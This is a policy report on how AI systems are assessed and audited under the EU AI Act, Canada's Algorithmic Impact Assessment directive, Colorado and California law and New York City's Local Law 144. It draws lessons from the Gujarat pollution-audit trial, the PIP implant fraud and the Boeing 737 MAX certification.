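Hundreds of companies already assess lifts, toys and medical devices as notified bodies. The European Union wanted to spare them a second full examination of things like their independence and internal organisation. Under the amended Article 28, a company can submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, and the authorities examine it in one procedure. Existing notified bodies can use the same procedure to add designation under the AI Act. They can also reuse documents from their earlier designations, and a body designated under several product laws has to apply only once.

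However, the single procedure exists only where the product law also provides for it. Until legislators add it to the medical device law, for example, assessors of those devices have to apply separately, though they can reuse their documents.

Article 43(3) also temporarily lets existing product assessors assess high-risk AI in the products they already cover. The authority that designated them under product law must have checked them against the AI Act's requirements on independence, professional integrity and technical staff, and against its ban on designing or advising. The assessors must then apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

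The text does not make clear when the temporary power ends. Recital 18 describes a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, until January 2028. On this reading, the power would cover early assessments but expire six months before August 2028, when the rules for AI in products start to apply and manufacturers need a valid assessment. The article itself sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power, so a body that applied on time could argue that it may continue while the authority considers its case. This second reading seems more likely, because recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. It would also avoid a gap in the summer of 2028. A manufacturer of fracture-detection software would still be wise to ask its notified body when it intends to apply.

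### How many notified bodies exist

By early December 2026, countries had probably not yet designated any notified bodies under the AI Act. They have been able to do so since August 2025, but many were slow to set up the necessary authorities. Germany's implementing law passed the Bundesrat, the upper house of its parliament, only in July 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*. After the political agreement on the Digital Omnibus, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027.

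Accreditation has moved faster. On 10 March 2026, the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for all three types of biometric system, and called itself the first certification body with such an accreditation. The announcement describes DEKRA as authorised to carry out conformity assessments but does not mention notification. Accreditation means the council considers DEKRA competent, but a notifying authority still has to designate and notify the company before DEKRA can issue the certificate the maker of the stadium cameras needs. Being accredited should make that step quicker.

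Many existing assessors may not apply for designation under the AI Act. At a conference reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, Koen Cobbaert of the device maker Philips cited a Team-NB figure that only 20 of its 44 members were interested. He expected the field to consolidate and was concerned for manufacturers that want to keep the same notified body for device law and AI. A speaker from BSI, a British-based certifier, said the main obstacles were a lack of guidance and difficulty recruiting competent staff.

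Team-NB warned of bottlenecks towards the end of the transition period, since authorities have to designate the bodies before the bodies can assess products. The association has an interest in longer deadlines and lighter procedures for its members, but it is right about this order. The late harmonised standards will add to the work because assessors have to examine each provider's own solutions in more detail.

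Certifiers are selling voluntary assessments. Germany's technical inspection companies will offer a joint AI certificate as a regular service from 2027, after trials with a software firm, a nursing-care service and the police of Baden-Württemberg (TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*). This work gives assessors experience before the legal procedures begin. The certificate does not replace an assessment by a notified body, even if its issuer later becomes one.

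### Public authorities as assessors

Under the Act, each member state must make sure that its market surveillance authority can act as the notified body for biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities (Zenner, 2024). That authority will usually be the data protection authority or another body with similar guarantees of independence. A data protection authority's lawyers know a great deal about unlawful uses of personal data, but an Annex VII assessment also requires engineers who can test a face recognition system at night and in the rain.

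A public assessor does not lose income when it refuses a certificate, and the police can keep sensitive databases away from private companies. But the same authority must later supervise the system it approved. If the system misidentifies people, the authority has to investigate a fault it may have overlooked. Separate teams for approval and supervision would reduce this problem, but the Act does not require them.

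The Commission chooses the notified body for systems that the AI Office supervises, including AI within very large online platforms and search engines, but the provider still pays the body. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs it badly.

### When the assessed company pays

The provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, so a strict assessor risks losing customers to a more lenient one. This can affect the result even without bribery. For example, an assessor can ask for one test fewer, or accept an explanation it would have questioned from a less valuable customer.

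A certifier that approves a dangerous product can, however, lose its designation and reputation, and injured people may sue it. The AI Act's rules on parallel applications and refusals also make it harder for a company to shop around for an assessor, but it can still ask several about their prices and methods before it applies. The EU's 2008 model clauses prohibit tying assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments, but Article 31 of the AI Act does not repeat that sentence.

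The best evidence on the payment problem comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another system at 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, continued to hire their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives:

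- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many auditors had reported figures just below the limit, which suggests that they chose a convenient number rather than measured carelessly. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came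 from the incentives and not from selecting better auditors.

Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation among plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment as part of a reform of its audit rules.

The trial is strong evidence that changing how assessors are paid can change both what they report and how companies behave. It can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. The effect might also be smaller in Europe, where notified bodies have accreditation and often well-known names to protect.

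A more important difference for AI is that Gujarat's auditors measured a physical quantity against a legal limit. When an engineer repeated the measurement at the same chimney, a large discrepancy was hard to explain away. A second assessor could rerun a face recognition test and compare the number of false matches, but could not prove in the same way that the first assessor was wrong to call the number "appropriate". Repeat checks on AI assessments would therefore work much better for test results than for the judgements based on them.

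Random assignment would also achieve little if only a few assessors were available, for example if only two bodies in Europe are designated to assess emotion recognition. Central payment and repeat checks would be feasible even then, but the AI Act provides for neither, and its ordinary procedure resembles the old system in Gujarat. The AI Office's procedure is closer to Gujarat's new system because the provider cannot choose its assessor. However, the law does not require the Commission to choose the assessor at random or to have the results checked.

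### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold silicone breast implants with a CE marking for more than a decade. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German company. PIP had approval for implants with a medical-grade silicone gel, but filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. At least around 300,000 women in dozens of countries received the implants. They ruptured more often than other makes, though an EU scientific committee later found no reliable evidence that ruptured PIP implants were more harmful than other ruptured implants.

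TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also assessed the design file, which described the approved gel. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP's employees could hide the containers of industrial silicone and the records that mentioned it. TÜV Rheinland did not examine the company's business records or order tests of finished implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures.

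The device directive of 1993 allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test products, but did not require them to. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying the approved gel in the quantities it needed. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. They had to take all necessary steps only when they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court left liability towards patients to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim, while the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

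PIP committed fraud, which can deceive even a conscientious assessor, but the procedure made the deception easy. The auditors checked the company's documents against the rules and had no duty to check whether the implants matched those documents. The case also shows that the payment problem is not the only weakness of outside assessment, since an assessor that PIP had not chosen could have missed the fraud by following the same routine.

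In 2013, the Commission recommended unannounced audits and tightened the supervision of notified bodies for medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 then made many of the checks compulsory. Annex VII of the AI Act contains few of them:

| Medical devices since the reform | AI systems under Annex VII |
|---|---|
| Surveillance audit at least once a year | Periodic audits, with no fixed interval |
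| Unannounced audit at least every five years, with product tests | No rule on unannounced audits; the body may retest systems |
| For the highest class, checks of essential materials, including quantities bought and used where appropriate | No equivalent check against the system in use |
| As a rule, the same lead auditor for no more than three years in a row | No rule on rotation |
| National and EU experts jointly assess a body before designation | The national authority assesses it, and others can object |

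AI in medical devices benefits from both sets of rules because its assessment remains part of the device procedure. The maker of the fracture software must therefore expect an unannounced visit, unlike the maker of the stadium cameras. Legislators could change this by revising the device rules. The TÜV-Verband has warned that reform plans in the European Parliament's health committee would reduce independent checks and exempt devices from parts of the AI Act. Its members earn money from these checks, but after the PIP scandal, those who want to remove them should have to justify doing so.

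The software equivalent of the hidden gel would be a company submitting one model for assessment and running another for its customers. It might do this to save computing costs, or because it changed the model and did not want to wait for approval. An assessor could detect the difference by sending the same test images to the approved model and the version in use, without warning the provider. This would cost much less than a factory visit. Under Annex VII, notified bodies may carry out additional tests during their audits but, as under the old device directive, they are not required to.

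### The Boeing 737 MAX

About 1,500 Boeing employees could act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in certifying aircraft while Boeing paid their salaries. An FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them. Delegating this work is practical because the FAA could hardly employ enough specialists for every part of an aircraft. American aviation also had an excellent safety record under delegation.

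Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS was originally designed to work only at high speed and could move the stabiliser on the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and it could activate repeatedly. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Key FAA engineers did not learn how much more powerful the system had become.

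Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification to Boeing. It delegated 28 of 87 certification plans at first and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (US Department of Transportation inspector general, 2020). The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and the crews could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people.

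Some Boeing employees were authorised to act for the FAA, but Boeing decided on their careers and needed the 737 MAX on time. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a false activation of MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, within about four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House transportation committee, 2020) found that employees acting for the FAA knew of this test and did not report it to the agency. It also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of such employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

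Delegation explains only part of the failure. It put the people who had the information about MCAS in a position where passing it on could harm them. But FAA staff could have asked more about the system, and an independent assessor with the same incomplete information might also have approved it.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but limited it. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and these employees must be able to speak directly to FAA staff. Manufacturers face penalties if their managers pressure these employees. The FAA also may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. These changes have not removed the conflict, and in 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against these employees.

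The AI Act has a partial counterpart in the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches of the Act, including a provider's own employees. However, under internal control, the employees who assess a hiring tool have no official role, approval from an authority or direct contact with one. They are in a weaker position than the Boeing engineers, although the harm they could overlook is usually less severe than a plane crash.

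The rule on pilots' reactions would be especially useful for AI. Providers often count on a person to catch the system's mistakes, such as a doctor who notices a missed fracture or a steward who rejects a false match at the stadium. That assumption can be wrong, as was Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. A notified body can ask for tests with real users if it finds the provider's evidence unconvincing, but Annex VII does not specifically require it to check the provider's assumption. Under internal control, the provider itself decides whether the assumption is sound.

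## Impact assessments by organisations that use AI

An impact assessment can turn out differently for two organisations that use the same system. Two cities can buy identical software that scores housing-benefit claims for possible fraud. In one city, an officer uses the score to decide which files to read first. In the other, a high score stops the payment until the claimant proves the claim is genuine. The provider's test results are the same for both, but a false alarm can leave a claimant without rent money only in the second city.

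The duty to carry out an impact assessment usually falls on the deployer, because it knows how its staff will use the software and whom the software will affect. The deployer describes the likely harm and how it plans to deal with it. There is usually no set standard to meet, so the deployer decides for itself whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

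Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system listed in Annex III. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies and to private entities that provide public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for Annex III systems.

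Under these limits, a public hospital that ranks job applicants with the call-centre hiring software must assess the effects on their rights, but the call-centre company does not have to. The hospital also does not have to assess its software for finding broken bones, because that software is high-risk under the product route and not under Annex III. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU, in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), criticised this limited scope and the minimal procedural safeguards. One reason to start with public bodies is that a benefit claimant has nowhere else to apply. But a rejected job applicant often has little choice either, and private employers hire most of the EU's workers.

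The assessment has six required elements. A city that wants to use the fraud software might fill them in like this:

| Required element | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | An officer sees the score before deciding whether to ask for bank statements |
| Period and frequency of use | Every new claim, about 4,000 a month, for three years |
| People likely to be affected | All claimants, especially those with irregular wages |
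| Specific risks of harm to them | False alarms delay payments, and some tenants fall behind with the rent |
| Human oversight | Officers can overrule the score, and a second officer must approve any suspension of payments |
| Measures if the harm occurs | Emergency payments, a complaints office, and a limit on false alarms above which the city switches the software off |

The city takes some of this information, such as the known error rates, from the instructions that the provider must supply. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. That saves work, but a provider's standard text will not cover how this city treats tenants in arrears. The city must update the assessment if it finds that one of the elements has changed.

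The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and submits a completed template, according to the paragraphs quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. The authority does not have to reply, and the deployer does not have to wait for approval. Public authorities must also register their use of the system in the EU database with a summary of the findings, although police, migration and border authorities may omit the summary. Banks and insurers do not have to publish anything. The 2024 Act's standard fines cover breaches of the deployer's general duties in Article 26 but not breaches of Article 27, so the penalty for skipping an assessment depends on national law.

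Much will depend on the template questionnaire that the AI Office has to write. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the origins of the duty and proposes the main elements of a model template. Two human rights organisations have since published a guide that aims to make the assessment more than a formal compliance exercise, according to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*. A questionnaire makes answers easier to compare but also easier for deployers to copy from one another.

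### The overlap with data protection

Many deployers already have a similar duty under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation describes what it will do with the data and why, judges whether this is necessary and proportionate, and assesses the risks and the measures against them. Private companies have this duty too, so the call-centre company will normally have to assess its hiring software under the GDPR, even though Article 27 of the AI Act does not cover it.

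The GDPR also requires an organisation that cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk to consult the data protection authority before using the data. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice and can prohibit the use. However, an organisation can avoid the consultation by concluding that its own measures are good enough, so the authority is less likely to see a careless assessment than a careful one.

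Under the original Article 27, the fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" the data protection assessment wherever the latter already met an obligation, but it was unclear how much a deployer had to write twice. The European Union settled this in the Digital Omnibus, which lets a deployer refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them. The AI Office's template must allow for this where relevant. The city could reuse its account of the claimants and their data, then add what the earlier document lacked, such as the risk of rent arrears and the plan for emergency payments. Its fundamental rights assessment must still cover all six elements.

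The GDPR may also change. The Council of the European Union (2026) was still working on a separate set of amendments in May 2026, when it produced a compromise text. The Commission had proposed a common assessment template and EU-wide lists of the data uses that require an assessment, which would replace national lists that now differ.

### Canada's scoring tool

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal institutions to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a score, which determines the safeguards an institution must adopt. The directive covers any tool or statistical model that makes an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment, so it can apply to a simple formula as well as a neural network. It is binding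 government policy, not a statute, and does not apply to private companies or provinces. It also exempts some federal bodies, including the Auditor General.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, consists of 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the current generation of questions. Departments must state, for example, whether the effects of a decision are reversible, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, and whether the training data represents the people they serve. They must also state whether they considered a process without automation. Each scored answer earns points, and the calculation has four steps:

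1. Add up the points for risk. This is the raw impact score, *R*, with a maximum of 169.
2. Add up the points for mitigation, *M*, with a maximum of 77.
3. If *M* is at least 80 per cent of its maximum, which in whole points means 62, deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. The current score, *S*, is then 0.85 × *R*. Otherwise *S* = *R*.
4. Divide *S* by 169. A result of up to 25 per cent is level I, 26 to 50 per cent is level II, 51 to 75 per cent is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

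Suppose a department plans to let software approve or refuse applications for a disability benefit. Its answers might produce these scores:

| Risk area | Maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 55 | 29 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 94 |

At the design stage the department has 60 mitigation points, two short of the threshold for a deduction. Its score is therefore 94 out of 169, or 55.6 per cent, which puts the project at level III. The department has to complete the questionnaire again before launch. By then it has consulted a disability organisation and improved its audit trail, which brings it to 62 points. The deduction reduces the score to 79.9, or 47.3 per cent, and the project falls to level II although its raw risk score is the same.

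The level matters because the directive attaches different duties to each one. The main differences in its 2023 text are these:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As level III |
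| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | As level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Projects from level II upwards need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Instead of consulting experts, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Other duties, such as testing for bias and telling people how they can challenge a decision, apply at every level. In June 2025, the government amended the directive to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

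In the benefit example, two extra mitigation points would let the software refuse applicants without a person making the final decision, and the department would no longer need its deputy head's approval. The deduction gives departments a good reason to add safeguards, but its abrupt threshold also gives them a reason to look for two easy points. A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation score would avoid this.

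The weights cause another problem, because questions about data can add more points than questions about the effects on people. A system with the highest possible scores for impact and decision, and zero elsewhere, would get 60 of 169 points and be placed at level II. Few real systems would score this way, since software that seriously affects people usually handles their personal data too. But with a single total, a system that could cause one very serious harm can still score low if many of its other answers are harmless.

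The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer the less the department knows about it, at least until someone corrects the assessment.

The directive's requirement that a human make the final decision at levels III and IV may become harder to apply as departments adopt AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that an institution needs a way to apply the directive's conditions when it uses agents. If an agent collects the evidence and drafts the reasons, the officer who approves the last step formally makes the final decision but may have little basis for disagreeing.

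### Guidance from ISO and the Council of Europe

Organisations that fall outside these regimes, or that want a more detailed method, can use ISO/IEC 42005, international guidance published in 2025 on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society. It explains when to carry out an assessment, who should take part, who approves the result and when to repeat it. It also describes what to record, including the system's data and model, the setting in which people will use it, foreseeable misuse, and the benefits and harms for each affected group.

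The standard offers recommendations but sets no pass-or-fail criteria, so following it does not prove that a system is acceptable. It complements the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The call-centre company could use it to study how its hiring software treats people with career breaks.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. The name refers to a risk and impact assessment for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method has four parts:

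- **Context-based risk analysis.** The organisation studies the system, its setting and the rights at stake, and decides whether a fuller assessment is needed.
- **Stakeholder engagement.** It identifies the people who may be affected and involves them in the work.
- **Risk and impact assessment.** It judges how grave each possible harm is, how many people it would affect, how easily somebody could reverse it, and how likely it is.
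- **Mitigation plan.** It first tries to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, and provides for remedies where neither is enough. It repeats the assessment as circumstances change.

In the benefits case, HUDERIA would require more contact with claimants than Article 27, which does not oblige the city to speak to any of them. Tenants could tell the city how soon a delayed payment leads to a letter from the landlord, which the city's engineers are unlikely to know. HUDERIA also treats reversibility as a separate factor, so a payment that the city makes a week late is less serious than a delay that ends in eviction. Like ISO/IEC 42005, however, HUDERIA is voluntary guidance unless a government makes it binding.

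### Colorado's repealed assessments

Colorado came closest in the United States to imposing a general duty of this kind on private companies. Its 2024 act, SB24-205, would have required deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Deployers would have had to describe the system's purpose, data, performance and limitations, and analyse whether its use created a foreseeable risk of discrimination. The state's attorney general could have demanded to see the assessment. Companies that followed the rules would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless an opponent rebutted that presumption.

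Colorado's legislature postponed the state's AI Act from February to June 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed its repeal on 14 May 2026, before any company had to comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the pressure for repeal. Companies considered the act too complex and burdensome. Polis had warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the act, and later set up a working group to revise it. The AI company xAI asked a federal court to block enforcement, and the attorney general agreed to delay it.

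Supporters of the annual assessments argued that a woman rejected by a hiring tool sees only the decision about her, while the employer can compare thousands of decisions. An employer that has to make this comparison every year may find discrimination before it harms many more people.

The critics were right that the act left a lot undefined. It had no numerical test for discrimination, so a careful company could not easily tell when it had done enough. But legislators could have dealt with this through a standard template, simpler rules for small deployers or guidance on suitable tests. The complaints about cost were forecasts, because no company had yet carried out an assessment under the act.

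The replacement, SB26-189, is due to apply from 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it. It covers automated technology that materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and health care. Companies must tell people in advance that they use it. After an unfavourable decision, companies have 30 days to explain it and the technology's role in it. The person affected can correct false data and request a review by someone with the authority to change the result, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". Developers must tell deployers about known limitations and harmful uses.

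The rejected woman could correct a wrong employment date and perhaps get a second look at her application, but she could not demand a correction of the score itself. No employer would have to check whether the tool generally marks applicants down for career breaks. The 2024 act already provided for explanations, corrections and appeals, so the main loss is the regular search for patterns that no single applicant can see. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that only the attorney general can enforce the new act and, until 2030, must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. People can still sue under the state's discrimination laws, but they would have to find the evidence themselves.

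### California, South Korea and Brazil

Other governments have kept or proposed impact assessments, with very different degrees of compulsion:

| Place | Who assesses | Legal position | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Larger businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending | Privacy regulations in force since January 2026, with time until the end of 2027 for earlier uses | No, but businesses must file summary information with the privacy regulator |
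| South Korea | Companies whose products or services use "high-impact" AI | AI law in force since January 2026, under which companies must only make an effort to assess | No general duty to publish |
| Brazil | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | A bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 | The bill would make the conclusions public, except for trade secrets |

California's regulations have a clearer purpose than most. Their stated goal is to restrict or prohibit uses of personal data whose risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. A business must make this assessment itself, name an executive who certifies the filing to the regulator, and hand over the full report on request.

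South Korea uses government purchasing to encourage impact assessments. Government bodies must give preference to products that have undergone an assessment, so companies that want public contracts have a commercial reason to have their products assessed. This approach costs little to enforce, but it gives no incentive to companies that sell only to private employers.

### Environmental assessments and the courts

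Legislators took the idea of an impact assessment largely from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a pipeline. The agency must consider alternatives, including doing nothing, and publish the statement. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court said that the statute "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

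The duty has force because opponents can sue. In 2020, a federal judge ruled that the US Army Corps of Engineers should have prepared a full environmental impact statement before it let the Dakota Access oil pipeline cross beneath a reservoir on the Missouri River. The judge cancelled the permission and ordered the company to empty the pipeline. In 2021, an appeals court upheld the cancellation but not the order to empty the pipeline, so the oil continued to flow. In 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far such a study must go. Even at its strongest, the procedure could force an agency to complete the study but often could not force it to stop the project.

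Under a similar procedure in EU law, the developer of a motorway or a large power station writes a report. The authority consults the public, takes the report into account and gives reasons for its decision. Members of the public with a sufficient interest can challenge the decision in court.

Article 27 of the AI Act lacks most of these features. The city does not have to publish a draft of its assessment, answer comments or compare the fraud software with alternatives such as random checks. The Act gives claimants no specific right to challenge a poor assessment in court. They can complain to the market surveillance authority, but they would first have to know what the city wrote, and the public database contains only a summary. Canada's tool is closer to environmental law because it includes a question about alternatives and comes with a duty to publish.

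Courts have occasionally enforced impact assessments for AI through other laws. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales examined South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in public places. The police had carried out a data protection impact assessment, but the court found it deficient because it rested on the mistaken view that the use respected the right to privacy. The police had also never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, which breached a separate equality duty. The National Physical Laboratory, a British public research institute, later tested the force's software for such bias and reported in 2023. The judgment therefore helped to produce evidence that a better assessment would have contained, but the case depended on a claimant with lawyers who could read the original assessment.

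### Evidence from completed assessments

Most of the evidence on completed assessments comes from Canada, where departments have to publish them. Under the 2023 changes, announced in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must publish both the assessment and the findings of any expert review before launching a system. According to the government's report on its 2022 consultation, participants did not think publication was enough. They wanted better assessments that were easier to find, stronger oversight and a public register of systems.

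The government released a first register in November 2025, compiled partly from the published assessments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. About 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. The entries described what the technology did and how it improved efficiency, but generally left out the judgement and training that staff need and how staff deal with uncertain results. The entries give readers little help in challenging a system's decisions. The researchers studied the register's descriptions and did not test the systems. Many of the systems make no decisions about members of the public, so the number of entries cannot show how many departments failed to carry out a compulsory assessment.

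The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system in employment insurance, completed under an older version of the tool, explains that officers recalculate a file if the client makes an inquiry and that a separate branch reviews certain disputed issues. The department's own answers gave the system a raw score of 30 and placed it at level I. At that level the directive did not require notice to clients or an expert review, which might have questioned those answers.

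Canada's immigration department uses an automated system to sort temporary visa applications by risk, which affects how officers handle them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's published assessment and the published expert review with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited effects. The applicants could not tell how officers judged their files, and tried to work out the criteria by comparing their cases with those of strangers.

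One of the main differences was that applicants described long waits and uncertainty that affected their families and plans, while the assessment did not adequately treat delay as a harm in itself. This is a serious omission for a system whose purpose is to sort applications. The comparison is limited because people who post on Reddit may be unusually frustrated, and applicants can blame software for delays that have other causes. But it supports the case for consulting affected people before launch, as HUDERIA recommends.

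Researchers know much less about whether assessments change decisions. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes an experiment in which 38 university students played roles such as product manager and completed one of three existing questionnaires for an imagined generative AI system. Some became more aware of the risks and of AI experts' responsibility to deal with them. They also doubted whether people could foresee and prevent harm by using the questionnaires. The students had no deadline or budget to defend, so they could change their minds more easily than a department that has already paid for a system.

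Canada could produce better evidence with little extra work. Departments complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, but they have to publish only the final version. If they published both, outsiders could see whether a department had dropped a risky feature, added a human reviewer or only raised its mitigation score slightly.

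## Legally required audits of hiring tools and online platforms

Two laws already require independent audits of automated systems in use. New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers hiring and promotion tools, since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These audits are supposed to establish what a system has actually done, whereas an impact assessment mostly records an organisation's expectations. Both laws also require the results to be made public.

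### Who must have a hiring tool audited

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the passage quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection revised its draft rules twice before enforcement began, CIO Dive reported.

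The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people, but only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the narrow definition in DCWP's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's.

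Suppose a firm in Brooklyn uses the call-centre hiring software and gives its score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 40 per cent and a typing test 20 per cent. The firm needs no audit, because the score counts for no more than the interview. It would need one if it raised the score's weight to 45 per cent and lowered the interview's to 35. The firm decides for itself whether it needs an audit and does not have to report that decision to anyone.

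The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The ordinary audit fee does not count as a financial interest. Auditors do not need a licence or accreditation. A vendor can commission one audit for many customers, but each employer is still responsible for having a valid audit.

The employer must publish on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

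### The impact ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 150 |
| Selected | 60 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In this example, women are selected at two-thirds the rate of men. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but not by age or disability.

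Local Law 144 sets no passing score. It does not use the rule of thumb that US federal agencies enforcing job discrimination laws adopted in 1978, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

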